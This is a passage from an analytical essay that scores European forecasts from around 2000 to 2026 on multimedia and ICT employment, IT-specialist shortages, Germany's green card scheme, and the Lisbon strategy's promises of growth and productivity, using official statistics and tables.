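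The forecasters expected more than half of the growth to come from two small categories. Multimedia producers would grow from 28,000 jobs to 143,000, and call centres from 21,000 to 92,000. Of the 115,000 new multimedia jobs, they expected 85,000 to be in companies that set up online shops and office networks, rather than in film-making or game design.

Official German figures can be used to check the forecast at 1999, two years in. A government action plan, which Selhofer quotes, combined counts for 1997 and 1998 from industry associations and the Federal Statistical Office with estimates for 1999.

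| Industry | Forecast, 1997 to 2002 | Official count, 1997 to 1999 | Position in 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and IT services | 233,000 to 364,000 | 232,000 to 297,000 | Ahead of schedule |
| Telephone services | 219,000 to 219,000 | 221,000 to 237,000 | Growth that was not forecast |
| Consumer electronics | 41,000 to 44,000 | 41,000 to 35,000 | Wrong direction |
| Electronic components | 36,000 to 45,000 | 84,000 to 82,000 | Not comparable |
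| IT hardware | 44,000 to 47,000 | 147,000 to 136,000 | Not comparable |
| Multimedia producers | 28,000 to 143,000 | No such category | Unknown |
| Call centres | 21,000 to 92,000 | No such category | Unknown |

Software is the only large category where the forecasters' starting figures match the official ones and the forecast was for a big change. Half of the expected jobs had appeared two-fifths of the way through the forecast period. The forecasters were also right that services would grow much faster than manufacturing, but they didn't predict the decline in consumer electronics. In components and hardware, the official starting figures are two to three times as high as the forecasters', so the two sources must have counted different firms.

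For multimedia, the only outcome data come from HighText Verlag, which published the industry's newsletter and yearbook. It estimated that multimedia and online companies had about 55,000 jobs in 1999. The forecast rise from 28,000 to 143,000 implies 74,000 jobs by then if growth was linear, which would put the industry behind the forecast, but 54,000 if it grew at a constant percentage rate, which would put it on course. HighText also estimated that the companies commissioning multimedia work employed about as many people again on it. Including them would bring the total to over 100,000, far ahead of the forecast. An earlier survey, which counted 30,000 jobs in 1996, found that half of those people were freelancers rather than employees.

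The evidence so far does not show what happened by 2002. The boom in internet shares ended in 2000, after the last of these counts, and the forecasters had placed most of their growth in the kind of company that depended on the boom. The total of 1,069,000 has to remain undetermined. Scoring it properly would require applying the firm's own list of industry codes to German employment records for both years. Without codes for multimedia producers and call centres, a scorer would have to leave out more than half of the forecast growth or guess where the official statistics had put it.

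In 1998 the European Commission forecast that the audiovisual sector, which employed 950,000 people in 1995, would grow by 70% by 2005, and that this "could translate into 300,000 new jobs". That is 32% more jobs from 70% more business, so the Commission was careful to allow for a large rise in revenue per worker. But it didn't list the industries it meant, and the forecast's score can depend on which ones are counted. In Germany, employment in film, video and cinema rose by 36% between 1997 and 1999, while broadcasting, which was more than twice as large, lost almost 10% of its jobs. Employment in the two combined grew by less than 2%.

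A study for the Commission two years earlier had forecast one million new jobs in Europe by 2006 from a wider "content" industry that included publishing. If someone found that media employment had risen by 400,000, they could report that officials had been too pessimistic or much too optimistic, depending on which forecast they chose. This forecast must therefore count as undetermined, like the Commission's audiovisual figure.

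Austria provides a clearer example of how such forecasts left out bad news. The Austrian Institute of Economic Research asked telecom, media and software companies about their future staffing needs and used the answers to forecast growth from 58,300 jobs in 1999 to 69,020 in 2003. The forecast left out the staff cuts everyone expected at Telekom Austria, the former monopoly. Between 1997 and 1999, the company's cuts had already offset most of the hiring by new competitors in fixed-line telephony, where total employment rose only from 19,100 to 19,500. Asking growing firms how many people they will hire measures gross hiring, but governments fighting unemployment need to know the net change.

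Selhofer observed that most studies ignored the jobs that new technology would destroy. One reason was that governments had no intention of stopping the information society, so they saw little practical use in knowing which jobs it would eliminate.

### Half of all jobs

The European Commission forecast that, by early 2010, half of all jobs would be in industries that produce IT or use it intensively. It never listed those industries, so whether the forecast came true depends on which ones are counted. The forecast could well have come true under the broad American definition, which may be the source of the wording.

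Under that definition, about nine in ten of the jobs in the American "almost half" would be in industries that used IT intensively, among workers such as nurses, bank clerks and warehouse staff. In the figures that Selhofer reproduces, these industries employed 41 million people in 1996 and were projected to employ 51 million by 2006. Employment in industries that produced IT was projected to grow from 5 million to 6 million over the same period.

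A claim of this kind can come true without technology creating any jobs. Hospitals hire more people as the population ages, and each hire adds to the total. The share also rises when other industries shrink. Between 2000 and 2009, industry, including manufacturing, fell from 25.7% to 22.3% of employment in the 15 countries, and agriculture fell from 4.1% to 3.4%. Any job losses on farms and in factories therefore raised the share, whether or not the workers found new jobs, so the forecast could have come true even with mass unemployment.

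Classifying workers by what they do gives a very different result. Brookings (2024), an American research institution, calculated that 9% of American workers were in highly digital jobs in 2002, 18% in 2010 and 26% in 2023. The Commission was writing about European industries, not American occupations, so these figures don't refute its claim. But around the Commission's deadline, fewer than one in five American workers had a job that Brookings considered highly digital, even though the United States was ahead of Europe in using the technology. The rise from 9% to 26% is also a much better measure of how work changed than a share of industries that was already 44% in America in 1989. The verdict on the Commission's claim is undetermined, and even a verdict of "true" would have been of very little use.

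### How the sceptics did

Some people had doubted the promises from the beginning. In 1995 the Commission appointed a High Level Expert Group on the information society, under the economist Luc Soete of the University of Maastricht. The group wrote in its final report, in 1997, that there was no reason why Europe's "dismal employment performance" over the previous six years "should suddenly be reversed to any degree" by the arrival of ICT. The experts did expect new forms of skilled work, and they wanted a common minimum of social protection so that Europe could benefit from them. Selhofer wrote that the Commission's later documents hardly repeated this caution.

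Europe's employment performance did reverse quickly. The 15 countries added 3.6 million jobs in 2000 and had another eight years of growth before the crisis. The report would have been badly wrong as a forecast of continued stagnation, but the experts had denied only that ICT would cause a recovery. The evidence on women, older workers and the business cycle mostly supports them. Their phrase "to any degree" was still an overstatement, because it rules out even a small contribution from ICT, and the growth of German software employment alone makes that hard to defend.

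The German Institute for Economic Research (DIW) took more of a risk by publishing numbers. In 1996 it forecast that employment in the German media and communication sector would grow by about half a per cent a year, from 1.9 million in 1992 to only 2.1 million in 2010, even if demand for the sector's services tripled. It expected media companies to stop adding jobs after 2000, and employment in equipment and communication services to grow modestly.

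A recount by DIW in 2000 suggests that even its forecast of slow growth was too optimistic at first. Under a narrower definition, which left out postal services, specialist shops and the photographic industry, employment fell by about 6%, from 1.6 million in 1992 to 1.5 million in 1998. The sector's share of all German jobs fell from 4.4% to 4.1%. DIW's larger point, that booming demand need not produce many jobs, held up well.

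The figures for the following years were more favourable to the optimists. The German government's count, based on yet another definition, rose from 1.67 million in 1997 to an estimated 1.74 million in 1999, around four times the annual pace DIW had forecast. But the definitions differ widely. For 1998, the government put media employment at 691,000 and DIW put it at 470,000, mainly because the government included 284,000 printing workers. DIW's forecast for 2010 is therefore undetermined, like the one from Booz, Allen & Hamilton. Both forecasts could have come true if the older industries had declined fast enough, because the consultants had left out printing and publishing and included call centres.

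Selhofer's review explained why optimists and sceptics disagreed about the same economy. Following the DIW researcher Wolfgang Seufert, it separated three effects of technology on work: new kinds of job that need new qualifications, more jobs in a particular sector, and more jobs in the economy as a whole. Employers in 2000 badly needed programmers and network engineers. This was evidence only of demand for certain skills, which can exist whether total employment is rising or falling, but politicians took it as a sign that ICT would reduce unemployment.

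The three effects turned out differently. New occupations did appear, as almost everyone had expected. Some sectors grew fast, notably software, while others that analysts had grouped with them shrank. For the economy as a whole, Selhofer concluded that digital technology would not cure unemployment and was unlikely to free Europe from it "anytime soon". That forecast had no date, but eight years is a fair test. The 15 countries had 13.5 million unemployed people in 2000 and 13.7 million in 2008, before the crisis raised the number to 17.4 million. On net, all the extra workers came from population growth and from people who had not been looking for a job.

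## Scoring the forecasts of a shortage of IT specialists

In February 2000 the European Commission warned that Western Europe's shortage of IT specialists could grow from 500,000 to 1.6 million by 2002. The shortage is demand minus supply, or the number of jobs for which employers would find no qualified worker. In 2002, however, IT firms were cutting staff. Forecasters later predicted large shortages for 2003, 2005, 2015 and 2020. Over the same period the number of employed IT specialists kept growing, and in the later years it grew faster than the forecasters expected.

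### One estimate, many citations

The market research firm IDC produced the figure for Microsoft and published it in September 1998. IDC estimated that employers in the 15 member states, Norway and Switzerland would have 510,000 unfilled technology jobs at the end of that year, and 1.6 million by 2002. EITO, the industry yearbook, repeated the forecast in 1999. The Commission cited EITO, according to *Tackling the skills gap* (Bibby, 2000), a report for the trade union federation UNI-Europa.

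IDC soon raised its forecast of the shortage to 1.7 million by 2003. Anna Diamantopoulou, the employment commissioner, used the new figure in a speech. CORDIS's *ICT skills are key to full employment* attributes the figure only to "research". Datamonitor, another research firm, used IDC's predictions to estimate that the shortage would cost Western Europe €380 billion over three years. All of them relied on IDC, though a reader could have thought that several organisations had measured the shortage.

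EITO's 2001 yearbook contained a much larger figure, also from IDC, of 3.8 million by 2003. *European skills shortage in ICT and policy responses*, by the economist Hannes Leo, shows that the total more than doubled because IDC was counting more kinds of worker. The shortage of ICT professionals was still 1.7 million, but IDC had added shortages of 2 million "e-business professionals" and 180,000 call centre workers.

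### A small difference between two large numbers

IDC expected demand to rise from 9.47 million jobs in 1999 to 13.07 million in 2003, and supply to rise from 8.61 million people to 11.33 million. The forecast shortage of 1.74 million is the difference between the two 2003 figures, so a small error in either would change it a lot.

| Demand in 2003 | Growth in demand per year from 1999 | Shortage if supply is 11.33 million |
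|---|---|---|
| 13.07 million (IDC's forecast) | 8.4% | 1.74 million |
| 12.42 million (5% lower) | 7.0% | 1.09 million |
| 11.76 million (10% lower) | 5.6% | 0.43 million |
| 11.33 million (13% lower) | 4.6% | None |

If demand is 5% (0.65 million jobs) lower than forecast, the shortage shrinks by more than a third. If supply is also 5% higher, the shortage falls to 0.52 million, less than a third of the forecast. Few of the Commission's other forecasts came within 5%, so nobody had good reason to expect that accuracy here. Any error in the shortage also carried over into Datamonitor's cost estimate of €380 billion.

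### What IDC left out

To estimate demand, IDC interviewed more than 12,000 IT managers about their spending plans and converted the plans into hours of work. It checked the results against trends at recruitment agencies. To estimate supply, it asked universities how many students they expected to graduate, and assumed that people retraining from other industries would make up 12% of new supply.

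IDC mentions no adjustment for wages in its description of this method. When workers are scarce, employers usually offer higher pay, which draws people in from other occupations and leads some firms to hire fewer. The fixed 12% for retraining doesn't allow for more people retraining as jobs became easier to get. Firms could also send work abroad. Bibby reports that the Indian software industry's turnover grew from $558 million in 1993–94 to an estimated $6 billion in 1999–2000. IDC acknowledged that a shortage would increase outsourcing, but treated this as a cost of the shortage.

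The most serious omission was the possibility that demand would fall. IDC asked managers about their plans during a boom, when many were also paying for work to stop their systems failing at the start of 2000. That work had a fixed end date. Leo adds that businesses find it hard to predict which skills they will need more than six months ahead, but IDC forecast three or four years ahead.

National studies mostly found much smaller shortages than IDC did. IDC forecast that Austria would be short of 85,000 specialists in 2003, while an Austrian study put the shortage in 2002 at 7,400. For the Netherlands, IDC gave a figure of 119,000 and two Dutch ministries gave 24,000. Finland's labour ministry expected a shortage of 8,000 to 12,000, about half of IDC's 21,000. These studies differ in scope and dates, but Leo concluded that IDC's estimates were either an upper limit or, at worst, a gross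 overstatement.

Leo also found an odd pattern in IDC's country figures. As shares of total employment, demand and supply were almost perfectly correlated, and the shortage was nearly as closely correlated with both. None of the three had a statistically significant correlation with how much a country spent on ICT. Countries with many IT workers may really have had the largest shortages. Leo thought IDC's method might have produced the pattern, but IDC hadn't published enough detail for anyone to check.

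### After the crash

In 2001, a year after technology shares began to fall, Leo wrote that industry reports gave the impression that the shortage had "almost vanished", and that the labour market was "balanced at best". In the United States, the main industry association cut its estimate of the shortage from 843,000 to 425,000 in a year. IDC's forecast for EITO, published in 2001, did not reflect the downturn.

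In *e-Skills in Europe*, Hüsing, Korte and Dashja (2015), of the German research firm empirica, describe a direct test for a shortage, taken from the OECD. If employers can't find enough specialists, vacancy rates should rise, vacancies should take longer to fill, or wages should increase. But they note that comparable vacancy and wage figures for individual occupations were hard to obtain even in 2015. Nobody can therefore say exactly how many IT jobs were unfilled across Europe in 2002 or 2003.

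Employment figures are enough to score the forecast, though. If a shortage of workers had been limiting hiring, employers would have hired nearly everyone who became available, and employment would have grown about as fast as supply. In the version for EITO, IDC expected the supply of ICT professionals to grow by 15.6% between 2001 and 2003. The EU's labour force surveys show that employment in core computing occupations grew by only 0.3% in 2002 and 1.4% in 2003, an achieved share of 0.11. The surveys cover fewer occupations than IDC's forecast and a different set of countries, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

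The forecasts of a shortage of 1.6 million specialists in 2002 and 1.7 million in 2003 were therefore wrong. Some employers probably still lacked particular specialists, but the Commission had warned about the total shortage. IDC had expected a 33% shortage in internet networking and only 3% in work on large central computers, so a shortage in one field could have coexisted with layoffs in another.

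In 2002 IDC again projected a shortage of 1.7 million, this time for 2005. Learning News' *European ICT skills shortage still significant, despite economic woes* reports that CompTIA, an industry association, and VUE, a computerised testing company, commissioned the forecast. Both recommended training and certification. Their commercial interest is a reason to look for an independent estimate, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong. The new forecast is harder to score because core employment grew by 8.5% in 2005, which could reflect strong demand, plentiful supply or both.

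Leo's own forecast, that the shortage would return with the next upswing, was vaguer but more accurate. Hüsing and colleagues report that demand for ICT workers exceeded supply in almost every recent year except those just after the crash.

### Germany's green card

The forecasts also influenced policy. Kolb's *Background* traces Germany's "green card" for foreign IT experts to complaints by BITKOM, the IT industry association, and other lobby groups. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder announced the scheme at a computer fair in early 2000. According to Eurofound, the government first planned 10,000 permits of one to five years, alongside 20,000 extra training places. It later allowed up to 20,000 permits. Digital Journal's *Green Cards?* reports that the industry had said it needed 75,000 to 100,000 specialists at short notice.

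Internet News' *Foreign IT Workers Affected by German Slowdown* (2001) put the number of permits at 8,556 after almost a year and reported that some holders were already facing layoffs. In summer 2001, according to IT World Canada, BITKOM estimated the German shortage at 444,000 and expected it to grow to 723,000. Its 2001 estimate was already higher than IDC's forecast for 2003.

By July 2003 the government had issued 14,876 permits, according to Kolb's *How successful was the German Green Card?* That is 74% of the quota and less than 4% of the shortage IDC had forecast for Germany. DW's *Green Card Numbers Below Target* (2004) gives a total of 17,177 by August 2004, but about 5,000 of those permits were for stays of one to three months.

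The low take-up doesn't by itself prove that the shortage was small. The scheme was bureaucratic and let specialists stay for only five years. Kolb also points out that large companies could already transfer staff from their foreign offices, so smaller firms used the scheme most. But employers took up about 8,600 permits in the first year and only about 3,100 a year in the next two. The five-year limit applied throughout, so falling demand more likely explains the drop.

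Even so, the green card was not necessarily a mistake. Companies with up to 500 employees received about three-quarters of the permits, which gave them access to workers whom larger rivals could already bring in. The labour ministry said that each permit had created 2.5 further jobs, according to Personnel Today's *Work permits to meet IT shortages*, but that figure came from an initial survey, and employers might have created some of the jobs anyway. The government also limited the harm a wrong forecast could do by issuing a modest number of temporary permits. If it had tried to fill BITKOM's 444,000 vacancies, far more people would have arrived just before the layoffs.

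### The forecasts for 2015 and 2020

The next round of warnings focused more on supply. Forrester expected a shortage from 2006, citing the retirement of older workers and a fall in the number of IT graduates. The number of computer science graduates in the EU actually rose from 109,000 in 2003 to about 130,000 in 2006, then fell to 111,000 by 2012. Core IT employment still grew throughout those years, including during the financial crisis.

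In 2012 the Commission was using an IDC forecast that Europe could lack 700,000 ICT professionals by 2015, according to Everett's *European eSkills Week*. A year later empirica forecast 510,000. In 2015 Hüsing and colleagues checked empirica's forecast and estimated that there were 373,000 vacancies. They counted online job advertisements in five countries, found 4.8 for every 100 ICT jobs, and applied that rate to the rest of the EU.

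| Forecast shortage | Made in | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million | 1998 | 2002 | Wrong; core employment hardly grew |
| 1.7 million | 2000 | 2003 | Wrong, for the same reason |
| 1.7 million | 2002 | 2005 | Undetermined |
| 700,000 | 2012 | 2015 | 88% too high |
| 510,000 | 2013 | 2015 | 37% too high |
| 756,000 | 2015 | 2020 | Undetermined |

The forecasters predicted a rise from an estimated 274,000 vacancies in 2012 to 510,000, and the achieved share of that rise is 0.42. Assuming that vacancies would stay at 274,000 would have given a smaller error, so the gain over that baseline is −0.38. These scores are approximate because the 2012 estimate came from a survey of employers, not from advertisements.

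Even the 373,000 vacancies were not all evidence of a shortage, because firms always have some jobs open while they look for candidates. About 210,000 ICT practitioners were also unemployed in 2014. Subtracting them from that year's 365,000 vacancies would leave a shortage of only 155,000, although some of them may have lived in the wrong country or had outdated skills.

In June 2015 the Commission was using a forecast of 825,000 vacancies in 2020, according to CIO's *EU faces IT staff shortfall of 825,000, redoubles training* (2015). Five months later Hüsing and colleagues put the figure at 756,000. They called it a "(theoretical) figure" for jobs that employers could create if enough skilled people were available, and warned that vacancies which stay open year after year eventually disappear as firms abandon projects or move work elsewhere. By their own account, then, the figure was not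 a prediction of how many vacancies would be counted in 2020.

These qualifications soon got lost. Kolding, Sundblad and colleagues wrote in *Information management* that "according to the EU" there would be a shortage of 750,000 by 2020. They cited empirica's working paper, which was not an EU forecast and took its demand figures from IDC. Three of them worked for IDC, so they were attributing to the EU an estimate based partly on their own firm's data.

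### More jobs than expected

The forecasters who overestimated the shortage for 2015 underestimated the number of jobs. In 2013 empirica expected 7.50 million ICT jobs in 2015, but there were already 7.54 million in 2014, and it later estimated 7.68 million for 2015. By that estimate, the number of jobs rose by about 274,000 from 2012 to 2015, compared with an expected rise of about 101,000, which gives an achieved share of 2.7.

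Both errors probably arose because the forecasters underestimated how many people could do the work. In empirica's model, employment can grow only as fast as qualified people become available, so underestimating their number leads to forecasts of too few jobs and too many vacancies. Hüsing and colleagues admitted that they had underestimated employers' ability to recruit people without ICT degrees. In some recent years there had been more than twice as many new jobs as new ICT graduates.

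They allowed for more such recruits in their next forecast but still expected only 9% more ICT jobs in 2020 than in 2014. The Brussels Times' *ICT workforce hits 10 million in EU, growth slows sharply in 2025* reports Eurostat figures showing growth of 7.1% in 2020 alone. Eurofound's *EU set to miss ICT employment targets* gives 5.6 million ICT specialists in 2011 and 10.3 million in 2024, an average increase of nearly 5% a year. At that rate, employment would have grown by about 30% between 2014 and 2020, more than three times the forecast and also above the 19% that empirica thought possible if employers filled every vacancy.

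Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, also seems to have been too cautious. It projected that the number of ICT professionals would grow by 11% between 2018 and 2030, after growing by 29% in the previous 12 years. The wider group of ICT specialists grew by 13% in 2020 and 2021 together. Cedefop's narrower group may have grown more slowly, and the forecast can't be scored until 2030, but it would take an unusual slump for it to come true.

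The forecasts from the boom were too high, however. Core employment took until 2006 to grow by the amount IDC had expected between 2001 and 2003. It grew by about 30% in the nine years to 2010, whereas IDC had expected demand to rise by 38% in four years. IDC was right that the occupation would keep growing, but it greatly overestimated the speed. Later forecasters, whose data included the slump, underestimated it.

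The European Union now has a target of 20 million ICT specialists by 2030. Eurostat counted 10.45 million in 2025, or 5.0% of everyone in work. The European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026) puts this at 78% of the level needed by 2025 to stay on course. Eurostat's growth rates imply about 9.4 million specialists in 2022, when the EU adopted the Digital Decade programme, so the achieved share was only 0.10 after three of the eight years.

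Reaching the target would require growth of almost 14% a year, but growth slowed to 2.6% in 2025. The Commission expects about 12.2 million specialists in 2030 and 20 million only in 2052 without further action. Eurofound's *IT sector in focus* (2026) forecasts a smaller shortfall of 5 million, which implies 15 million specialists. It puts recent growth at 7 to 8% a year, but its own totals for 2011 and 2024 imply less than 5%. The Commission's projection is much closer to the recent trend.

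The target is the number of specialists governments want, and employers may not want to hire that many, so a shortfall of 7.8 million against the target would not be the same as a shortage of 7.8 million workers. Eurofound does report that 57% of firms with open IT vacancies had difficulty filling them in 2024. That is good evidence that recruitment is hard, but it doesn't show how many jobs stay empty.

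### Whether the warnings prevented the shortages

A forecaster could reply that the shortages failed to appear because people acted on the forecasts. A forecast can be right at the time and still not come true if governments then fund more courses, workers retrain and firms raise pay. It would be unfair to mark down such a "self-defeating" forecast for prompting the action that prevented the shortage. The Commission had allowed for this by making its forecast conditional on too little training.

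This defence can be tested. If people averted a shortage by responding to the warning, employment should rise above its earlier trend as vacancies fall. The extra workers should also arrive before the forecast's deadline, through the courses or work permits that the warning prompted. If vacancies disappear while employment stalls, employers more likely stopped wanting the workers.

The evidence for 2002 and 2003 fits a fall in demand. Leo estimated that a new university course takes five to seven years to produce graduates, so courses planned after IDC's 1998 warning could not have helped before 2003. Universities later produced only about 21,000 more computer science graduates a year, and the green card brought in fewer than 15,000 people in three years. Retraining is faster, but if it had filled the gap, employment would have grown. The Commission's forecast was therefore wrong even allowing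 for its condition.

The defence is stronger for 2015, when employment was higher than forecast and vacancies were lower. Hüsing and colleagues partly credited government policy, noting that the average score for countries' digital skills policies rose from 2.37 to 2.87 out of 5 between 2009 and 2013. But the number of computer science graduates was falling for most of that time, so many of the extra workers must have come from elsewhere.

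Employers had long hired such people. A 2001 British study cited by Hüsing and colleagues found that most graduates in ICT jobs did not have an ICT degree. Kolding and colleagues interviewed 11 large companies in Europe, one of which aimed to fill 80% of its roles by retraining its own staff, partly because this was cheaper than hiring. Another expected automation to make some of its service work 40% more efficient. Firms would probably have responded to scarce and expensive workers in these ways even if nobody had published a forecast.

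A scorer would need evidence that a forecast changed what people did before giving it credit. The scorer could look for training budgets that cite the forecast and check what jobs the trainees took, or compare countries that acted on the warning with similar countries that did not. Forecasters could make this much easier by publishing two figures: the shortage they expect if training continues as before, and the shortage if training expands by a stated amount.

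## Scoring the promises of growth and productivity

The European Council wrote at Lisbon that the shift to a digital economy "will be a powerful engine for growth, competitiveness and jobs". From 2000 to 2007, the economies of today's 27 EU member countries grew by 2.2% a year, more slowly than in the late 1990s. Growth in labour productivity (output per hour worked) had also slowed in Europe after 1995, while firms and households were going online and American productivity growth was speeding up.

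Growth is harder to score than internet access or employment, because almost everything affects it. The leaders did at least give one number, average growth of around 3% a year.

### From a requirement to a prospect

The 3% figure appeared before the summit, in a 22-page paper that the Portuguese government, the summit's host, sent to other governments in January 2000. According to Agence Europe's *Portuguese document for Lisbon Summit considers 3% average growth rate for EU* (2000), the paper said that Europe needed 3% growth over the next decade to allow the necessary reforms. The summit's conclusions called 3% a "realistic prospect" if the reforms went ahead, so a rate first described as necessary became one that the leaders expected. The conclusions give no calculation to support it. Agence Europe's *Overview of "conclusions"* (2000) lists the figure among the most controversial passages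 and describes the final wording as a compromise.

At the time, 3% looked cautious. Less than three weeks after the summit, the Commission forecast growth of 3.4% for 2000 and 3.1% for 2001 (Agence Europe, *Broad economic policy guidelines are strongly influenced by Lisbon summit*, 2000). So the leaders were predicting that the existing boom would continue at nearly the same pace. Growth across the current EU members and the United Kingdom was actually 3.8% in 2000 and 2.3% in 2001, according to KSH, Hungary's statistical office. In March 2001 the European Council still expected reform to make it possible to "continue to achieve growth averaging around 3 per cent" (text printed by Agence Europe).

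The other promises had no numbers. The leaders wanted Europe to "catch up with its competitors" by connecting more homes and businesses, which is a target rather than a forecast. The European Commission later said it had considered the internet "a potential source of productivity growth", which by itself is only a statement of potential. The leaders' phrase "will be a powerful engine" is a forecast, but it has no threshold for scoring it.

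### What the models said reform was worth

Five years into the strategy, Commission staff collected estimates of what reforms like those agreed at Lisbon would yield. The European Commission's *The economic costs of non-Lisbon* (2005) describes two sets of simulations in some detail.

One set covers reforms of product and labour markets. The modellers assumed that the reforms would bring an extra 1.5% of working-age people into the labour force, lower wage demands by 1%, and cut firms' mark-up of prices over costs by half a percentage point. They also assumed a one-off 1% rise in total factor productivity, the part of output that more labour and capital do not explain. In the simulation, GDP was 3 to 4% higher after seven or eight years, and there were five to six million more jobs. These figures almost exactly match what the Commission had promised at the relaunch a month earlier, so the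 simulation may well have been the source of that promise.

The other set adds spending on education and research, more integrated markets and better access to finance for risky investments. The modellers estimated that all this would raise growth by half to three-quarters of a percentage point a year over five to ten years. After a decade, GDP would be about 5% higher at the bottom of that range and 7 or 8% higher at the top. The Commission staff put the higher figure in their summary.

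Some of these gains were assumptions. A 1% rise in total factor productivity directly raises GDP by about 1%, so the modellers had themselves entered between a quarter and a third of the gain in the first simulation. Such simulations also often assume that governments carry out every reform at once, and generally ignore the short-term costs of adjusting. The Commission staff acknowledged these limits and warned readers not to add the results of different studies together. They also thought the estimates might be too low, because the models left out ways one reform could make another more effective.

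But the headline estimate for Lisbon was about four times the estimated gain from earlier reforms. The same survey cites a Commission estimate that GDP in 2002 would have been 1.8% lower without ten years of the single market programme, which had removed barriers to trade between member countries. Both estimates came from simulations, but the single market one covered reforms that governments had actually made.

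The survey also makes the original 3% look less realistic than it did in 2000. The Commission put the Union's potential growth, the rate it could sustain without overheating, at 2 to 2¼%. Adding the highest estimate of the gain from reform gives 2¾ to 3%. On the Commission's figures, growth could be sustained at 3% only if governments carried out a very large package of reforms and the effects were at the top of the estimated range.

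Like the promise of six million jobs, the model estimates have to count as undetermined, because no data series shows Europe without the reforms.

### How computers raise output per hour

Technical progress in making ICT raises productivity directly. If a chip factory's workers produce twice as much computing power in the same hours, their output per hour doubles, and national productivity rises in proportion to the industry's size.

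Other industries gain by buying the equipment, since an accountant with a computer can usually process more invoices than one with a ledger. They can gain further by reorganising around it. *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) describes how this happened in banks. Computers let branch staff sell mortgages and insurance directly to customers, and let regional managers monitor branches remotely. Banks then needed far fewer branch managers and changed many of the remaining jobs. A bank that bought the same computers but kept its old structure would have missed most of this gain.

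Economists separate these effects with a method called growth accounting. In its simplest form:

Growth of output per hour = (ICT capital's share of income × growth of ICT capital per hour) + (other capital's share of income × growth of other capital per hour) + growth of total factor productivity

The shares are there because the method assumes that each kind of capital earns what it adds to output. Fuller versions also include a term for changes in workers' skills. Suppose output per hour grows by 2% a year in an invented economy:

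| Source of growth | Calculation | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| More ICT capital per hour | 5% of income × 12% growth | 0.6 |
| More of other capital per hour | 30% of income × 2% growth | 0.6 |
| Total factor productivity in making ICT | 5% of output × 10% growth | 0.5 |
| Total factor productivity everywhere else | What remains of the 2% | 0.3 |

The last row includes the gains from reorganising, but nobody measures it directly. It also includes any errors in measuring the other three rows and output, so a small figure there may mean that firms failed to reorganise or that statisticians missed the gains.

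Growth accounting also shows that a large percentage for ICT can be misleading, because ICT's share of productivity growth can rise simply when other sources of growth have weakened. In 2005 the Commission attributed 40% of the Union's productivity growth to ICT. Productivity was then growing by about 1.4% a year, so ICT contributed a little under 0.6 points. The same contribution would have been only 24% of the 2.3% growth that Europe had before 1995.

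### Growth of 3% a year

The leaders promised 3% growth "for the coming years" without giving an end date. A scorer could end the period in 2007, before the financial crisis, or in 2010, when the strategy ended. The averages below come from Eurostat data in FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product for European Union (27 Countries from 2020)*, which is adjusted for inflation and covers today's members throughout.

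| Period | Average GDP growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1995 to 1999 | 2.6% |
| 2000 to 2007 | 2.2% |
| 2000 to 2010 | 1.3% |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.0% |
| 2019 to 2025 | 1.2% |

Growth of 3% a year would have made the economy 23% larger in 2007 than in 2000. It was 16% larger, an achieved share of 0.70. By 2010 the same rate would have made the economy 34% larger than in 2000, but it was 14% larger, an achieved share of 0.41.

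Those shares are generous, because nobody in 2000 expected zero growth. A better test compares the forecast with the assumption that late-1990s growth would continue. For 2000 to 2007, that baseline of 2.6% was 0.4 points too high and the forecast of 3% was 0.8 points too high, so the gain over the baseline is −1. The leaders had expected growth to speed up, but it slowed even before the crisis.

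The choice of countries makes little difference. With the United Kingdom included, KSH's annual growth figures average 2.3% for 2001 to 2007. The 15 countries whose leaders met at Lisbon probably grew slightly more slowly, because nearly all the later members grew faster.

The European Commission's 2010 evaluation was much more favourable, describing growth before the crisis as "just short" of the envisaged 3% average. The annual figures don't support this. Even with the boom year of 2000 included, the pre-crisis average is just under 2.5%. The average for 2004 to 2007 alone is 2.7%, but that leaves out the slump in the middle of the period, and the promise was about an average.

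The Commission also undermined its own case. In the same evaluation, it called the pace of reform "slow and uneven" and said that governments still had not done all they had promised. Growth close to 3% without most of the reforms would mean that they were less necessary than the leaders claimed. According to the data, growth fell well short, so the leaders can say that their condition was not met. That defends the 3% figure as a conditional forecast, but it doesn't help anyone who had used it as a plain forecast of European growth.

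Ireland, Greece, Luxembourg, Spain, Finland and Sweden did average at least 3% growth a year from 2001 to 2007. But internet access was a poor predictor of which countries did well. Greece, the least connected member in 2002, grew by 4.1% a year, while Germany, which was much better connected, grew by 1.4%. Many other things differed between the two countries, but if the internet had driven growth as strongly as was promised at Lisbon, the pattern should have been clearer.

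### Catching up with the United States

Measured by GDP growth, Europe's performance looks almost equal to America's. From 2001 to 2007, the European Union's economy grew by 2.3% a year and the American economy by 2.5%. But Europe was also adding millions of workers, and an economy can grow through more hours of work without producing more per hour.

Bloom and colleagues cite estimates that American output per hour grew by 1.3% a year from 1980 to 1995 and by 2.2% a year from 1995 to 2006. Europe's growth rate fell from 2.3% to 1.4% over the same periods. Europe therefore went from catching up with the United States by one percentage point a year to falling behind by 0.8 points a year.

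A difference of 0.8 points a year adds up to about 9% over eleven years. The economist Bart van Ark wrote in an essay for BBVA OpenMind that output per hour in the euro area rose from 85% of the American level in 1980 to more than 95% in 1995. If the euro area then lost 9% relative to the United States, it fell back to about 87%, giving up most of its gain since 1980.

About half of that decline came before the Lisbon summit, so not all of it can count against the strategy. But the leaders still missed their aim of catching up, and in 2010 the European Commission acknowledged that the Union had failed to close the gap in productivity growth with leading industrialised countries.

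The jobs promises may have made the productivity promise harder to keep. When people with few qualifications find work, total output rises, but average output per hour can fall without anyone being worse off, because many of them produce less than the average worker. Bloom and colleagues accept that this effect explains part of Europe's slowdown, but report that most analysts still see a substantial gap after allowing for it.

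### Why Europe gained less from the same machines

IT capital per hour worked was growing by about 22% a year in both Europe and America, although America had started from a higher level. Anyone could buy the equipment at broadly similar prices, yet it seemed to do less for productivity in Europe.

*The EU-US total factor productivity gap*, a 2008 European Commission paper, traced most of the gap to a few industries: retail and wholesale trade, finance, business services and ICT manufacturing. Europe did considerably better than the United States in network utilities. Explanations that apply to Europe as a whole, such as a general dislike of risk or a lack of computer skills, do not easily account for this pattern, because they would be expected to affect more industries.

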